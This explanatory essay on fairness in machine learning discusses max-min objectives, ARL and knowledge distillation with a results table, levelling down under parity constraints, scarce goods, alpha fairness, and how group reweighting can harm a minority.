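Chai, Jang and Wang (2022), in *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation*, evaluated ARL on parity between groups. They argue that max-min objectives can be "too strict" to improve group fairness, since a better result for the worst-off group need not narrow any gap. They also argue that such objectives tend to require similar results for all groups, and that this greatly reduces accuracy. Max-min fairness does not require similar results, but its solution often equalises them when one group can gain only if another loses, as at the cut-off of 40 in the lending example.

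Their alternative first trains a large "teacher" network until it overfits. A smaller "student" then learns from a mixture of the true class labels and the teacher's probabilities. They used a linear adversary for ARL, as Lahoti and colleagues recommend, and averaged five runs. The table's parity gap is their measure of demographic parity, and lower is fairer. Each cell gives results for ordinary training / DRO / ARL / distillation, using the standard softmax version of distillation. Adult here is the version of the dataset that Ding and colleagues rebuilt.

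| Task and group | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (%) | Equalised odds gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 64.1 / 62.7 / 63.2 / 63.5 | 23.3 / 21.4 / 21.4 / 19.5 | 38.3 / 30.4 / 29.5 / 21.3 |
| COMPAS, sex | 64.1 / 62.7 / 63.2 / 63.4 | 19.2 / 19.6 / 18.9 / 16.6 | 20.3 / 18.8 / 19.1 / 14.3 |
| Adult, race | 85.4 / 82.6 / 83.4 / 84.6 | 12.3 / 12.3 / 12.3 / 10.6 | 14.4 / 13.7 / 14.0 / 10.3 |
| Adult, sex | 85.4 / 82.6 / 83.4 / 84.6 | 17.6 / 17.2 / 16.6 / 15.6 | 18.8 / 17.6 / 16.5 / 12.2 |
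| CelebA, attractiveness by sex | 81.7 / 76.6 / 77.1 / 80.9 | 18.6 / 17.3 / 17.2 / 15.3 | 26.4 / 23.3 / 21.4 / 11.4 |
| CelebA, sex by age | 90.4 / 74.5 / 84.3 / 89.2 | 16.7 / 16.7 / 16.2 / 12.2 | 17.3 / 16.5 / 15.5 / 10.1 |

ARL had a smaller equalised odds gap than ordinary training in all six comparisons, so Chai and colleagues understate its benefit when they write that DRO and ARL bring no notable improvement in fairness. On COMPAS, the gap by race fell by almost nine points, far more than the variation between runs can explain, although Lahoti and colleagues had found no clear benefit on that dataset. The gains by race on Adult were negligible.

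The figures better support the complaint about accuracy. ARL lost about one point of accuracy on COMPAS, two on Adult and between four and six on CelebA. Distillation was more accurate than ARL and had smaller gaps throughout. FairRF, which uses features related to the protected group, was also more accurate than ARL on the two datasets where it was tested.

The researchers were testing their own method, which is one reason for caution. Another is that their tables give the overfitted teacher an accuracy of 84.4% on COMPAS, about 20 points above every other classifier. A model that has memorised its training data should not be so much better on new defendants, so the 84.4% may be its accuracy on the training data.

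Their explanation of why distillation works is also doubtful. They argue that soft labels take weight away from misclassified people and give it to people whom the student classifies correctly but with difficulty. The losses seem to support this. When a positive example's label is softened from 1 to 0.9, the loss falls from 2.30 to 2.08 if the student gives it a probability of 0.1, and rises from 0.11 to 0.33 if the student gives it 0.9. But training follows the gradient, and the size of the gradient with respect to the student's logit is the difference between the label and the prediction. This falls only from 0.9 to 0.8 for the misclassified person, but from 0.1 to zero for the other, so the soft label makes training concentrate relatively more on the misclassified person.

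A developer who finds max-min training too strict can also use a weaker version. Xu and Dolatabadi (2025), in *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities*, replace each example's loss $\ell$ with

$$\frac{(1+\ell)^{1+\beta}}{1+\beta}$$

which multiplies its gradient by $(1+\ell)^\beta$. At $\beta=0$ this is ordinary training. At $\beta=1$, an example whose correct class has a probability of 0.1 gets about three times the weight of one where it is 0.9, and at $\beta=2$ about nine times. Xu and Dolatabadi set $\beta$ and an overall weight for each known group. If $\beta$ is the same for everyone and each group's weight matches its size, the method needs no group labels. As $\beta$ grows without limit, however, the single worst example dominates.

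### Levelling down

*Levelling down* means making a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that parity constraints routinely cause it. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer first changes the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Once further changes would cause too many false alarms, the developer can still close any remaining gap by changing some white patients' predictions to "low risk". The system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

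Levelling down happens because parity does not specify the level at which the groups should be equal. Demographic parity is satisfied if everyone gets a positive decision, or if nobody does. Developers usually choose the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the classifier is unsure about the person, and both groups include such people. Lowering one group's rate of positive decisions a little and raising the other's a little therefore reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-off group's rate to match the other's.

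Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this with Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult data, allowing deeper decision trees so that the models could treat the groups differently. They separately enforced demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. Each time, the equalised rate rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the other. They admit that this does not prove levelling down in their sense, because the loss to one group may have been necessary for the other's gain. Developers often report only the gap between groups, which doesn't show who gained and who lost.

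Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise *strict egalitarianism*, the view that only equality matters. On this view, if public housing had been distributed unequally, abolishing it would be an improvement in at least one respect. Few egalitarians are strict, since most also care how well people fare. Mittelstadt and colleagues think developers have adopted the strict view by accident, because gaps between groups are easier to measure than welfare.

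They propose minimum rates instead, such as a true positive rate of at least 85% in every group. In the lending example, the most accurate cut-off that meets this requirement is just above 40, close to the max-min answer. The software package *OxonFair* (2024) lets developers set such minimums. Other proposals still aim for equality but do not allow any group to end up worse off than it was without the constraint. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equal benefits with such a floor, and *Yielding Fairness* (2026) requires that no group's level of harm increase.

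According to *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024), max-min training and minimum rates are both meant to avoid harming other groups unless that helps the worst-off. This holds when the groups are known, but when they are unknown, protecting an artificial collection of hard cases can make results worse for every real group. For example, ARL's accuracy fell to chance on the hospital records that Martinez and colleagues used.

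### When the good is scarce

The objection to levelling down is strongest in cases like medical diagnosis, where diagnosing one patient correctly takes nothing from another. It is weaker when the resource being allocated is limited. Suppose a university has 100 scholarships and two groups of 100 equally qualified applicants, and its model awards 80 scholarships to one group and 20 to the other. Awarding 50 to each takes 30 from the first group and gives them to the second. Because all 100 are already awarded, neither group can gain unless the other loses. *Resource-constrained Fairness* distinguishes these losses, which scarcity makes unavoidable, from levelling down that a developer could have avoided.

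Max-min fairness, as ARL defines it, may not reveal this inequality, because it measures accuracy rather than who benefits. If past committees also favoured the first group, a model could predict their decisions equally well for both groups and still award the scholarships 80 to 20. Demographic parity would reveal the inequality.

Max-min fairness can also be applied to people's welfare instead of to loss, where it may require more than parity. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) studies *alpha fairness*, a family of goals in which a number $\alpha$ sets how much priority the worse-off get. At 0 only total welfare counts, and as $\alpha$ grows the goal approaches max-min. Parity usually corresponds to values well below 1. At 1, a widely used setting called proportional fairness, the best policy often selects the protected group at a higher rate than everyone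 else. This pattern changes when selection harms some members of the protected group, as a loan does if the borrower cannot repay it.

Even when opportunities seem scarce, their total number may not be fixed. Meta agreed in a legal settlement to reduce demographic differences in who sees certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the differences the settlement measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement's measures allow this because they do not require total views to stay the same.

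### When weights from known groups harm a minority

Group labels can also do damage when a developer uses them to set example weights. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a popular scheme that makes group and class label independent in the training data:

$$w=\frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

Suppose a disease affects 13.5% of a minority that makes up a fifth of the population, and 10% of everyone else. Overall prevalence is then 10.7%. Minority patients with the disease get a weight of about 0.79, and majority patients with it get 1.07. The classifier therefore learns to underestimate the minority's risk.

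Ionescu and colleagues simulated this situation 3,000 times, with 10,000 people each time. Under logistic regression, the share of the minority's cases that the classifier missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three quarters of that reduction came from the rise in the minority's miss rate. In a population of 10,000, the classifier would miss about 16 more cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority, so overall accuracy would hardly change.

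A small group suffers most because the weights pull each group's predictions towards the overall prevalence, which is close to the majority's. The higher-prevalence group's miss rate rose by only 2.0 points when that group was the majority. The weights reduced the minority's miss rate by 11.2 points when the minority had the lower prevalence. The same harm to a high-prevalence minority appeared with all six types of classifier. A decision tree had almost no gap before reweighting and a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterwards.

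These simulations assume that the recorded cases are correct. If doctors underdiagnose a condition in the minority, its recorded prevalence there will be too low, and the same weights may correct the error. The models also had the group label as a feature, so the effect could differ in a classifier that must infer the group from other data.

In a logistic regression that includes the group label, the weights multiply the odds of everyone in a group by roughly the same factor. As in the made-up groups above, this changes error rates but not the AUC within each group, so AUC(min) and AUC(minority) would not reflect the harm. Ionescu and colleagues did not test ARL. ARL's weights on Adult depended mainly on the class label, so they would tend to raise everyone's predicted chance of a high income instead of bringing the groups' predictions closer together.
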